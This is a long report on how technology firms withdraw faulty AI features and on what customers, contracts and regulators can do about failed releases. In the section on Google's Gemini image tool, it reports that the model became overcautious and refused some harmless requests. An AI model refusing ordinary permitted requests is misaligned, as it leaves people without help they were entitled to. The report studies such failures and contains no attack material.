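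In *Windows 11 To Get a 2026 AI Tax Break* (2026), Rob Helm, an analyst who follows Microsoft, attributes the spread of the buttons to an "AI tax", the burden every Microsoft product group bears to promote the company's AI strategy. If that is right, the people who maintain Snipping Tool may never have been free to leave Copilot out, and they needed an executive vice president's permission to remove it.

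### Copilot in Outlook

Microsoft also planned to show Copilot's suggestions in Outlook's search menu. It added the feature to its roadmap on 7 April 2026, with release due in June, according to the entry *Outlook* (2026). On 23 July it cancelled the feature and apologised for any inconvenience.

Accounts differ on whether anybody saw the suggestions. Office Watch's *Microsoft Cancels Copilot Search in Outlook, But the Copilot Button Gets Bigger* (2026) says that the rollout began in June and that Microsoft gave in after three months of complaints that AI answers were burying people's emails. Law says no customer received the suggestions, because the roadmap still listed them as "In development" when Microsoft cancelled them. Law's version is better supported. A June rollout would have left users less than two months to complain, so three months of complaints must have begun with the announcement.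 But Microsoft can be slow to update its roadmap, and a few users may have had the suggestions early.

Microsoft has not explained the decision. If complaints caused it, they did so before customers had changed how they work, when withdrawing the feature would disrupt them least.

Microsoft cancelled other Copilot features too. In April it cancelled email summaries through Copilot Chat in Outlook on computers and the web, but kept them on phones, according to its roadmap entry *RM503316* (2025). In August it cancelled an improved web search for Copilot in Excel, with the same stock apology, in *RM566872* (2026). Yet Microsoft continued to push Copilot as a product while dropping individual features. People with a suitable licence could still search Outlook with Copilot, and five days after cancelling the suggestions Microsoft announced a more prominent Copilot button for the older version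 of Outlook, in *MC1441784* (2026).

### A control that disappeared

In August 2026 Microsoft withdrew Domain Exclusion, a feature that administrators could have used to make Copilot safer. Copilot sometimes searches the public web to support an answer. With the feature, an administrator could list up to 1,000 websites for Copilot to ignore, according to Microsoft's notice of 1 July, *MC1411435* (2026). A hospital might have used it to keep Copilot away from sites that sell unproven treatments. Without it, the hospital has to let Copilot search the whole web or turn web search off.

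Microsoft marked its domain exclusion control for Copilot as launched on 20 July in its roadmap entry, *RM503144* (2025). The control lets administrators list sites that Copilot may not use. Microsoft rolled it back within days of promoting it, as Petri confirmed in *Microsoft Rolls Back Domain Exclusion for Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The company acknowledged that the control was important and said it was considering next steps, but gave no detailed reason for the rollback. Some administrators had instead wanted a list of the only sites Copilot may use, though it is unclear whether their criticism had any effect. By 1 September, Microsoft listed the control as rolling out again that month.

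Withdrawing a control can increase risk, unlike withdrawing an ordinary feature. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft rolls back Copilot web-domain exclusion control* (2026) warned that a customer might have designed a Copilot trial around the exclusion list and would now have an untested gap in its safety plan. With a recall notice, such customers would at least have known what was wrong and what to do in the meantime.

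### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot (then called Bard) at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing Gemini pictures that showed German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian people. Google admitted on 21 February that some historical images were inaccurate, and the next day it stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

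Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained the fault on 23 February. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that requests for a picture of a footballer, for example, would not always produce someone of the same race. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. A measure meant to prevent one kind of harm had therefore caused factual errors, and a reviewer who tested only for that harm would have counted those errors as successes.

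Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the feature that generates pictures of people to return within weeks, but it took six months. Google began restoring it on 28 August, first for paying customers and with a newer image model.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple's phones can combine several notifications into a one-line summary. In December 2024 one such summary, shown under the BBC's name, contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC announced on 13 December that it had complained.

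Apple first responded in early January 2025 by promising clearer labels to show that AI had written the summaries. More false headlines followed. On 16 January, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its phone software, and it released the change to the public on 27 January. Apple restored the summaries later that year in iOS 26, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

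The BBC could only complain, because it was not Apple's customer in this dispute and could not turn off the summaries on its readers' phones. It was better placed to complain than almost anyone, since it could publish the complaint itself. A local newspaper with the same problem might have waited much longer for Apple to act.

Google acted about a month faster than Apple, though Apple's false report of a suicide seems at least as serious as a wrong picture from Google. This is probably partly because Google makes its images on its own servers and can refuse requests there, while Apple's summaries run on the phone and Apple changed them through a software update. But Apple also spent time on a milder remedy, a label that would have warned readers to distrust the summary but not made it more accurate.

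### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Time to act | Who announced it | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Pictures shared by users | A day after Google admitted the errors | Google, then Raghavan | Reliability, caused by a safety measure |
| Recall made opt-in, 2024 | Tests by outside researchers | 18 days after the announcement | Davuluri | Safety: security and privacy |
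| Recall postponed, 2024 | The same criticism | 24 days after the announcement | Microsoft | Safety: security and privacy |
| Apple's news summaries, 2025 | Complaint by the BBC | 34 days to the test version, 45 to general release | Apple | Reliability |
| Copilot buttons in Windows, 2026 | Months of user complaints | 50 days from "pain points" to a promise, 92 to a report of removals | Davuluri | Annoyance |
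| Outlook search suggestions, 2026 | Unexplained; reportedly complaints | 107 days after the roadmap entry | Microsoft, on its roadmap | Probably annoyance |
| Domain Exclusion, 2026 | Unexplained | Three weeks at most after launch | Microsoft, in a community post | Unknown |

None of the firms publicly credited its own reviewers with finding the fault. Reviewers may sometimes have raised it first, but outsiders can rarely tell.

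### Does fast withdrawal show that correction works?

In these firms' defense, the first version of Recall never reached the general public. Researchers found the weakness before the launch, and Microsoft changed the default within about a week of Beaumont's tests becoming widely known. It then spent months rebuilding the feature. No review catches everything, and a firm that never withdrew a feature would be either extremely cautious or leaving its mistakes in place. Mocking firms for retreating might also lead the next executive to defend a bad feature.

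A critic would answer that outsiders did the testing. Beaumont and Hagenah tested Recall without pay from Microsoft, and the BBC monitored Apple's summaries because they attributed false statements to the BBC. Unlike users of a preview, the people who read the false headlines on their phones had not agreed to test anything.

Relying on complaints to correct errors also works much better for large groups than for small ones. Suppose the email assistant makes a grave error in one of every 10,000 summaries, one in 100 of the people affected reports it, and the firm acts after 50 similar reports. With ten million users, each getting a summary a day, the firm gets ten reports a day and acts after five days. If the error affects only 10,000 users at Portuguese-speaking clinics, they get one gravely wrong summary a day between them and the firm gets one report every 100 days, so it would take nearly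 14 years to act. In both cases 5,000 people receive a gravely wrong summary before the firm acts, but in the second case the firm would probably never notice a pattern.

The right reading depends on whether the firm could have found the fault itself with reasonable effort. Microsoft clearly could have with Recall. Google could probably have caught Gemini's error by asking for a few dozen historical scenes, though that test is easier to think of in hindsight. Apple could have had journalists compare a few thousand summaries with the original headlines. In these three cases, the withdrawal corrected a mistake that the firm should have caught before announcing or releasing the feature.

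Annoyance is different because a reviewer can't tell alone whether a Copilot button in Snipping Tool will irritate people; some may like it. To find out, the firm has to show it to users, preferably volunteers, though even a roadmap entry can be enough, judging by the Outlook suggestions. It is reasonable to let users test for annoyance, provided they can turn the feature off and the firm listens to them sooner than Microsoft did with Windows.

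OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o fits neither reading well. According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its measurements looked good and users in a trial had liked it, but later called this the wrong decision. The testers had done their job, but they had only an impression to offer against a large amount of favourable data.

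Firms could settle much of this argument by stating publicly, whenever they withdraw a feature, whether anyone inside had raised the fault before release. If nobody had, the firm needs better tests; otherwise, it needs to find out who decided to release the feature anyway, and why.

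## What customers and regulators can refuse

Customers and regulators can refuse a product, whereas the researchers who tested Recall could only complain, as could the BBC when it objected to Apple's summaries. Because customers and regulators don't work for the firm, no vice president can overrule them to meet a conference date, but their veto often has a narrower effect than an internal one. A hospital that refuses the hypothetical email assistant stops it only for its own staff. A regulator can protect many customers at once, though it usually acts after release.

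### Switching a feature off

An administrator can refuse a feature for a whole organisation or for some of its staff. If the administrator does nothing, the default setting determines whether the feature is on. When Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor in January 2026, it turned Claude on by default for most business customers but left it off in the EU and the UK. A large bank has people who read every notice of such a change, but the administrator at a small clinic may have other duties too, so the clinic will often keep the default.

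People in a meeting have some control over its AI tools. In July 2026 Microsoft began giving licensed organisers of Teams meetings a simpler way to turn off Copilot, Facilitator and Recap (Endicott, 2026, *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap*). Facilitator takes notes during the meeting, and Recap summarises it afterwards. Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes major Teams AI U-turn following user revolt*, attributed the change to a backlash from users.

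Microsoft refined these controls over the next four months. *Microsoft just gave Teams meetings a new layer of protection* (Endicott, 2026) describes a September change that lets administrators block outside bots that Teams has identified. By October, organisers and presenters with a Copilot licence could switch meeting AI on or off during a meeting. In *New Meeting AI toggle to control Copilot and Facilitator in Microsoft Teams*, Asböck (2026) thought this would help in sensitive discussions. According to Topedia Blog's *Intelligent Recap in Teams can now stay off* (2026), Microsoft separated Recap from Copilot in November, so Copilot users could turn on one without the other.

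These controls are useful, but whoever runs the meeting decides whether to use them. A patient who joins a video appointment can only ask the doctor to turn the AI off, or leave. Microsoft also builds the controls and can remove them, as it did with Domain Exclusion in August.

### Refusing a new model

Customers can refuse a feature much more easily than an update to the model behind it. Suppose a hospital tests an email assistant for two months, finds that it handles drug names well and switches it on. The supplier then replaces the model. The hospital can switch the assistant off, but it usually can't keep the version it tested.

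A Copilot administrator can refuse a supplier's models but can't choose a version, and deferred release only postpones certain features. When Microsoft planned to move customers' declarative agents to GPT-5.1, it did not offer to keep the agents on the old model.

Developers who build their own software on a cloud platform can usually choose a model version and keep it until the supplier retires it, which gives them time to run the same test emails through the old and new versions. A hospital that buys a finished assistant gives up this control in exchange for not having to build anything.

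A customer whose only option is to switch the assistant off will become less likely to do so over time. In the first week, switching it off barely disrupts a hospital's work. After a year, staff may have stopped reading long emails in full, and the hospital will probably accept a somewhat worse model to avoid retraining them.

### How many customers refuse

Many organisations seem to refuse Copilot at the start, when refusing is easiest. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a CoreView survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it would expose confidential data. CoreView sells software for managing and securing Microsoft 365, so it benefits from such fears.

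The survey's method is hard to judge because Palmer describes the respondents as security leaders but doesn't say how many there were or how CoreView chose them. The survey also groups delays with cancellations, so a bank that waited a month to tidy its permissions would be counted the same as one that gave up on Copilot.

The share of organisations giving the headline reason may be overstated too. Of those that had delayed or cancelled, 73% said it was because AI could surface confidential information. If two-thirds of all organisations delayed or cancelled, that is about 49% of the total. This is still a lot of customers, but the survey can't show how common refusal is among Microsoft's customers in general.

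In the survey, top executives were the most likely to have ordered a delay to Copilot (three-quarters had, compared with 60% of managers). The pattern is usually reversed inside a software firm, where product teams that want to ship appeal to executives. A customer's executives are held responsible for a leak and earn nothing from Copilot's sales.

### What the contract pays

A customer that has accepted a service can claim money under the service level agreement when the service fails. In the edition dated 1 December 2025, Microsoft (2025) promises not to change the terms during a subscription's first term. The same terms would therefore still have applied during the November 2026 outage to a customer who bought an annual subscription later in December 2025.

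For Exchange Online, Microsoft multiplies the minutes of each incident by the number of users affected, adds up the results, and compares the total with all the user-minutes in the month. The table shows the result for a 30-day month in which incidents affect every user.

| Downtime in the month | Uptime | Credit on that month's Exchange Online fees |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 43.2 minutes | 99.9% or more | None |
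| More than 43.2 minutes, up to 7.2 hours | 99% to just under 99.9% | 25% |
| More than 7.2 hours, up to 36 hours | 95% to just under 99% | 50% |
| More than 36 hours | Below 95% | 100% |

The November outage lasted 1,430 minutes by Microsoft's final account, so a customer whose users were all cut off throughout had 96.7% uptime that month and can claim 50%.

Suppose a hospital pays $4 a month for email for each of its 1,000 staff, or $4,000 in total, and receives a $2,000 credit after an outage. If each employee lost one hour of work, at $30 an hour, the hospital lost $30,000, or 15 times the credit. These figures are invented, but a small business may receive only a few dollars off a later bill, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage credits* (2026).

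Wages are also easier to count than the other losses. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) reported that almost all of England's NHS trusts lost email and that some hospitals cancelled appointments and operations, including caesareans. Courts postponed hearings. Ian Murray, a UK minister, told the Commons that emergency departments had stayed open and that there were "no major critical service impacts". A patient whose operation was cancelled might disagree, and has no claim under the hospital's contract with Microsoft.

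Microsoft's agreement makes credits the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" for poor performance or availability. It excludes lost revenue and forbids customers to withhold part of their fees. Microsoft also judges the claims itself, although it promises to do so in good faith.

To get even the credit, an administrator has to apply by the end of the following month (31 December for this outage) and describe what failed, for how long and for how many users. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 went down?* (2026) adds that Exchange downtime counts only if users could not send or receive email through Outlook on the web. Failures in the desktop or phone app alone earn no credit, but in November the web version failed too.

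The length of the outage was also disputed. Office Watch's *30 hour Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reported that Microsoft had first listed a start time of 10:05 UTC, which would make the outage 1,805 minutes long, and suggested that the firm had shortened it to pay less. Redmond thought the earlier time was an error. A fully affected customer gets the same 50% credit on both timings, because 1,805 minutes still leaves 95.8% uptime. The change hurts only some partly affected customers, because an organisation reaches the 50% band on the shorter timing only if about 30% of its users were cut off throughout, rather than 24% on the longer one.

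Copilot is a larger gap because Microsoft limits the agreement to the services it lists, and the December 2025 contents list has no entry for Microsoft 365 Copilot. It does list Copilot Studio, which customers use to build agents; Dragon Copilot, a product for clinicians; and the AI models on Azure. A hospital that paid separately for Copilot could therefore claim for losing email service but probably not for losing Copilot. Microsoft also excludes previews, so customers who try AI features early are not covered.

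Wrong answers do not count as downtime for Exchange Online, and the general terms exclude slow or degraded service unless a particular service's terms cover it. But Microsoft does make commitments in the same agreement about the voice quality of certain Teams calls and about how well its mail filter catches spam and avoids blocking good messages. A spam filter makes probabilistic judgements about emails, as the email assistant does, so Microsoft could in principle offer a credit for too many bad summaries. Summary quality would be harder to measure, because people agree more readily about what is spam than about what a summary should have included.

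Google and Amazon have used similar terms. In 2025, Google credited Workspace customers with three, seven or 15 extra days of service, depending on how far uptime fell below 99.9%. Amazon credited customers of Bedrock, its AI platform, with 10%, 25% or 100% of their fees. At 96.7% uptime, a Google customer would have received seven days, worth about 23% of a month, and a Bedrock customer 25%, so Microsoft's 50% is more generous than either. Bedrock's agreement covers an AI service directly, but it counts only requests that fail with a server error, so wrong answers don't count.

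### Leaving the supplier

A customer that finds the credit inadequate can refuse to renew, but the threat is weak without an alternative supplier. As many as 99% of UK civil servants use Microsoft for communications, according to Breese. Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, told her that for now there isn't necessarily a British product "that would be good enough".

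France has spent years building La Suite, an open-source set of office tools for public servants, partly so that one supplier's failure doesn't stop everyone from working. Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute wants governments to spread critical services over at least a couple more cloud providers, without expecting them to leave Microsoft or Amazon immediately. That would limit the damage from an outage and make a threat of refusal more believable, because a health service that already runs some hospitals on another system can move more of them. But staff would have to maintain and secure two systems.

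Some governments don't know how much bargaining power they have. In UK Parliament's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, said the UK government could not tell her committee how much it spent on IT or with whom. A buyer that doesn't know how much it spends with a supplier will struggle to use that spending to demand a say over updates.

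### Rules for the suppliers of banks

Regulators can act for customers who are too small or too dependent to refuse. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks of their technology, and puts their most important technology suppliers under direct oversight. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services.

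A lead overseer from one of the three authorities can demand documents from a critical supplier and inspect its premises. It can also recommend changes, including to how the supplier rolls out patches and updates. The supplier then has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it won't.

The overseer can fine a supplier for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, but not merely for rejecting a recommendation. The fine can be up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. For a supplier with a turnover of $300 billion a year, the maximum is about $8.2 million a day, or roughly $1.5 billion in all.

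National supervisors can stop a service through its customers. If a supplier leaves a serious risk in place, supervisors can order the banks they oversee to suspend some or all of their use of the service, and eventually to cancel the contract. A supervisor could hardly order every bank in a country to stop using Exchange Online without causing the disruption it wants to prevent, but it could more easily order them to switch off one assistant and keep their email. If Microsoft makes Copilot easy to separate from the mail service, it also makes Copilot easier to regulate.

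The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", under rules in force since January 2025. The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them. A designated supplier must report serious incidents and test its ability to recover. It must also manage changes to its services systematically, which comes close to regulating its release gates.

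On paper the UK regulators have the stronger power to stop a deployment, because they can directly order a supplier to do something or refrain from doing it, and can bar it from serving financial firms if it breaks the rules. But a supplier is outside the regime until the Treasury designates it, however many banks depend on it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers in the regime's first year.

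Both regimes protect the financial sector. Under DORA, an overseer can question Microsoft about its gateways on behalf of a bank in Frankfurt but not a hospital there, although the hospital may have more to lose when email fails.

### The AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models against the companies that provide them. The provider is Anthropic for Claude in Copilot and Microsoft for Microsoft's own models.

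The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds that a provider has broken the rules or that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The power to withdraw a model is strong and broad, because using it would affect every European product built on that model. It is aimed at large dangers, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. Worse summaries from an email assistant would be unlikely to qualify, so the Act leaves the same gap for ordinary product failures as the firms' own frontier frameworks.

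| Power | EU, DORA | UK, critical third parties | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, and inspect premises | Yes | Yes, and test the model |
| Fine | Daily penalties for failing to cooperate | No; the regulators rely on public censure and restrictions | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Stop a deployment | Order financial firms to suspend or end their use | Order the supplier to refrain, or bar it from serving financial firms | Require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model |
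| Approve each release in advance | No | No | No |

None of the three regimes requires a regulator's sign-off before an ordinary release, so regulators will often learn of a bad update when the public does. Their power to demand information may matter most in practice. Much of what the public knows about Microsoft's Code Red comes from memos that Reuters saw. An overseer could ask for such records, where they bear on services to banks, without waiting for a leak.

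### Inquiries after the November outage

The official follow-up to the November outage has so far been modest. The clearest example is a review by the UK's Parliamentary Digital Service, which runs Parliament's technology. According to a written answer of 1 December, UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026), debates in the Chamber went ahead on 13 November and normal service returned by 18:00. The review will assess the outage's impact and how Parliament could keep members and staff working if its usual services failed.

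Parliament is examining its own preparations as a customer. The examination may lead it to buy a second way of sending messages, but can't require Microsoft to change its gateways. Onwurah commented but did not announce an inquiry. The outage also affected Australia's federal police and Bureau of Meteorology, and the Australian Computer Society, a professional body, renewed its call for a national assessment of such risks, according to Dynamic Business' *ACS renews call for sovereign IT review after Microsoft outage*.

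No regulator appears to have announced a formal inquiry into the outage by early December, but only three weeks have passed, and supervisors may be asking questions in private. The US is also less equipped to investigate than it was after the 2023 hack of Exchange Online, because the government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025. Microsoft's own account therefore remains the main public explanation of what caused the outage.

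### Would outside approval slow repairs?

The firms object to outside control mainly because it would delay repairs, which is a fair concern in emergencies. If Microsoft had needed a regulator's permission to restart its gateways in November, a three-hour wait would have made the outage about an eighth longer. A public authority also could not read the file within Microsoft's one-hour target for urgent security patches. A supplier with customers in dozens of countries might also receive conflicting orders.

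Regulators can reply that they haven't asked for approval of each repair. Under DORA and the UK regime, supervisors look at how a supplier tests, releases and reverses changes in general, and leave individual repairs to its engineers. The November repair was slow for technical reasons, and better testing, which a supervisor can demand months in advance, might have saved more time than any approval would have taken.

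The firms could still answer that oversight slows people down even when it requires no formal approval. An engineer who expects to justify an emergency change to an inspector may spend 20 minutes writing notes before making it. That delay is a real drawback, though such notes would have helped Microsoft's responders in November.

The argument for releasing quickly is much weaker for new features, but model updates are harder to classify. A new model may resist hidden instructions better than the old one but misread drug doses more often, so a release that fixes a problem for the security engineer can also create a new risk for the hospital.

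A reasonable rule would let firms make emergency repairs at once and report them to the regulator within a day. Before a planned change of model, customers in critical services would get notice, and they could keep the old version for, say, 60 days while they tested the new one. The supplier would have to run both models during that time, and a hospital that stayed on the old one would remain exposed to its weaknesses. If attackers were already exploiting one of those weaknesses, the supplier should be able to retire the old model early, as long as the hospital could switch the assistant off instead of accepting the new model untested.

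## Whether culture, incentives or complexity explains the failures

A regulator that can demand changes from a supplier still has to decide which changes to demand. If engineers have got used to warning signs, the firm may need outsiders to check their judgement. If bonuses reward frequent releases, changing the bonuses would work better. If the services depend on one another too closely, separating them will help more than either of those steps. Organisational research offers a theory for each diagnosis, and each theory predicts different evidence.

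### Getting used to warning signs

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. After ten years of research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had followed the agency's rules. Engineers and managers had together come to see the seals in a way that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong" (quoted in Times Higher Education). Vaughan rejected the usual account that managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, had knowingly overridden engineers who objected.

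Engineers gradually came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals. When they found damage, they reviewed it, tried a remedy such as heat-resistant putty and formally accepted the remaining risk. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the remedies seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning safely. Each review also compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the limit on acceptable damage rose without anyone deciding to raise it. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

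Her explanation assumes that groups judge new evidence against what they accepted last time, treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, and sincerely believe they are being careful. An investigator should therefore find records of people openly discussing and accepting the same warning several times.

The hypothetical email assistant could drift in this way. Suppose reviewers accept a new model if it makes at most 10% more errors than the last one. If 3 in 100 summaries are faulty at the start, eight updates could raise the rate to 6.4 in 100, even though every update passed.

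Some organisations seem to resist drift. Researchers at Berkeley described "high reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology with fewer serious accidents than expected. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) examines what people in these organisations do from moment to moment. Weick and Sutcliffe later turned this work into five practices for businesses, presented in the University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected*. Staff treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank. If this theory is right, firms with these habits should have fewer or smaller failures than firms that run similar systems without them.

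### Following the targets

The incentive explanation assumes much less about what people believe. Staff do what brings them pay, promotion or a secure job, and mostly do so even when it conflicts with the firm's stated values. The management scholar Steven Kerr described in 1975 how organisations reward one thing while hoping for another. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom added a reason. When an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. For example, a firm can easily count releases but not the outages that a careful engineer prevented.

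*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) documents the effect at a Chinese medical-device company. The company required each of about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine those who repeatedly fell short. Many more people tried the assistant, but 31% of the queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work. Of the employees who used it, 12% sent exactly 200.

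The company later lowered the target to 100, and its branches adopted the change at different times, so the researchers could compare them. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task ones made up about 90% of the fall. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The study covered one company and didn't measure safety, but it shows that staff changed their behaviour within months because the target changed. For software firms, the theory likewise predicts that behaviour will change soon after the rewards do, even if the staff and the official values stay the same. It also predicts that failures will be more common where the rewards for shipping are strongest.

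### Systems that nobody can foresee

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however good its staff are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled one, each failure quickly causes the next, with little slack to absorb it. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, though they may be rare.

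Testing can't remove the danger, because there are too many combinations of conditions to test. A service with 20 conditions that can each be on or off, such as maintenance or a traffic diversion, has more than a million. Adding safety devices may not help either, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow's theory predicts that investigators will find several small faults, none alarming on its own, and a failure that spread faster than people could understand it.

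Weick and colleagues give people's habits a much larger role in preventing failures than Perrow does. If Perrow is right, better habits at a firm like Microsoft will delay the next large outage but won't prevent it.

### What the firms reward

Plenty of evidence shows that the large firms have pushed their staff to use AI. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools weekly, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). An internal leaderboard, KiroRank, ranked staff by tokens, the units in which firms measure and pay for AI use, and some employees ran pointless tasks to climb it. Amazon had told staff that their ranking would not affect performance reviews, but several thought managers were watching anyway, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*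 (2026).

Amazon closed KiroRank, an internal AI leaderboard, on 29 May 2026. The company told Lichtenberg, for *‘We may be flying blind’* (2026), that it was a trial version that only some employees had used. In a statement quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, Amazon also said that employees had built KiroRank without formal approval, and that the company neither requires teams to use AI nor tracks individual use as a measure of performance.

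Other reports are hard to reconcile with that last point. According to The Information, Amazon has used a system called Clarity to track how often employees use AI tools. Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* repeats the same outlet's claim that AI use counts in evaluations, including for promotion. *If Amazon Ring staff want a promotion* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Ring, Amazon's home-security business, explicitly required staff seeking promotion to show that they had used AI. Amazon may have changed these practices before it issued its statement, or the statement may describe company-wide policy but not the practices of individual divisions.

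The measure that replaced KiroRank could affect release gates more than KiroRank did. Amazon now uses "normalized deployments", which counts AI-assisted code that ships, according to the Miami Herald. Counting tokens led to money being wasted on pointless queries. The new measure discourages those queries, but it could also make engineers keener to get changes past their reviewers, so a firm that counts shipped code should also count how much of it fails.

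*'No Longer Optional'* (Davis, 2025) describes a 2025 email in which Julia Liuson, the head of Microsoft's developer division, told managers to consider employees' use of AI tools in performance reviews. A year later Microsoft was trying to limit its spending on AI. Jay Parikh, an executive vice president, wrote to staff that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for", and every division got a budget for AI use, according to TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* (2026). Parikh's reason was cost, and he told staff that the company was still "AI-first", as ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on 'tokenmaxxing'* reports. Since Microsoft also evaluates every employee on security, an engineer there may have had to show both AI use and attention to security in the same review.

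Google denied in 2025 that it considered AI use in performance reviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. It has since told Business Insider that managers may consider it, and some sales staff described informal weekly quotas, according to People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*. AI agents wrote about half of Google's code by the end of 2025, up from over 30% that April. In April 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai put AI's share of new code at 75%, according to Exponent's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)*.

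The evidence on layoffs is weaker. Roytburg reports that Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026. Those totals don't show how many of those people tested software or kept live services running. James Gosling, who created the Java programming language and used to work at Amazon, has blamed the company's instability partly on layoffs in teams that critical infrastructure depended on, according to a summary of an article in The Register. He knows the company, but he gave an opinion without a count of those layoffs. Fortune (2025) warned against attributing the October cuts, or recent ones at Microsoft, mostly to AI replacing workers.

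Companies mostly keep their sales targets for AI products private, but they publish their capital spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company were on course to spend a combined total of nearly $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. Their executives have a reason to release AI features early, because customers eventually have to pay for that spending.

All of this shows that there was pressure, but showing that it caused an outage would require linking it to a particular decision. The closest evidence comes from a software engineer in Amazon's retail division, whom the Guardian called Denny. He said the pressure to use AI had led to "worse quality code", according to People Matters, but he did not connect this to an outage.

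### Two readings of the November outages

The cluster of outages in mid-November 2026 revived the argument. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems that write and change code might be contributing to them.

David Woods, an emeritus professor at Ohio State University who studies how complex systems fail, blamed haste. "We're cutting out the cross checks, we're cutting out the tests," he told Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*. He thinks firms are making ever more complex systems run faster and more cheaply without enough thought about how they might fail. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live services, instead called the outages cascading failures, a decades-old problem she compared to gridlock spreading from one broken traffic light. She said they had nothing to do with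 writing or shipping code with AI.

Figures from Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of outages, support both sides. It received nearly six million reports of problems in the US in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. The number of reports depends heavily on how many people a failure reaches, so one outage at Microsoft can produce a record week, whereas each major outage adds only one to the outage count, whatever its size.

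Having three major outages rather than five doesn't show that software is getting more reliable either. If major outages happen independently at an average of five a month, about one month in four will have three or fewer. Three outages scattered at random over 30 days will also fall within a single week about 14% of the time. John Herrman of New York magazine therefore had some grounds for suspecting a "lumpy coincidence" (quoted in Mathis, 2026, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*). Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, used a lower bar for "major" and counted seven organisations with major outages in five days.

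Fong-Jones was describing how the failures spread, while Woods was explaining why firms weren't ready for them, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. A cascade can be an old kind of failure and still do more damage at a firm that has cut its stress tests. The evidence on Microsoft's outage better supports Fong-Jones, since the published account describes an overload and Microsoft denies that AI agents were involved. Supporting Woods's claim would require a list of tests that particular firms used to run and then dropped. Nadella has said that Microsoft should have tested more, but that could mean it never had the right test, not that it dropped one.

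Woodruff accepts Microsoft's denial and finds it worrying, because it means that people designed, reviewed and tested the failed system in the old way. If they couldn't foresee this failure in code they had written themselves, they may do worse with code they have barely read. This fear about future outages is reasonable, but it doesn't explain this one. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that AI code has caused outages at four in five organisations. That share makes the fear more plausible, though a firm with one brief failure counts the same as a firm with 50.

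### The explanations applied to three incidents

The table sets out what each explanation predicts about three incidents.

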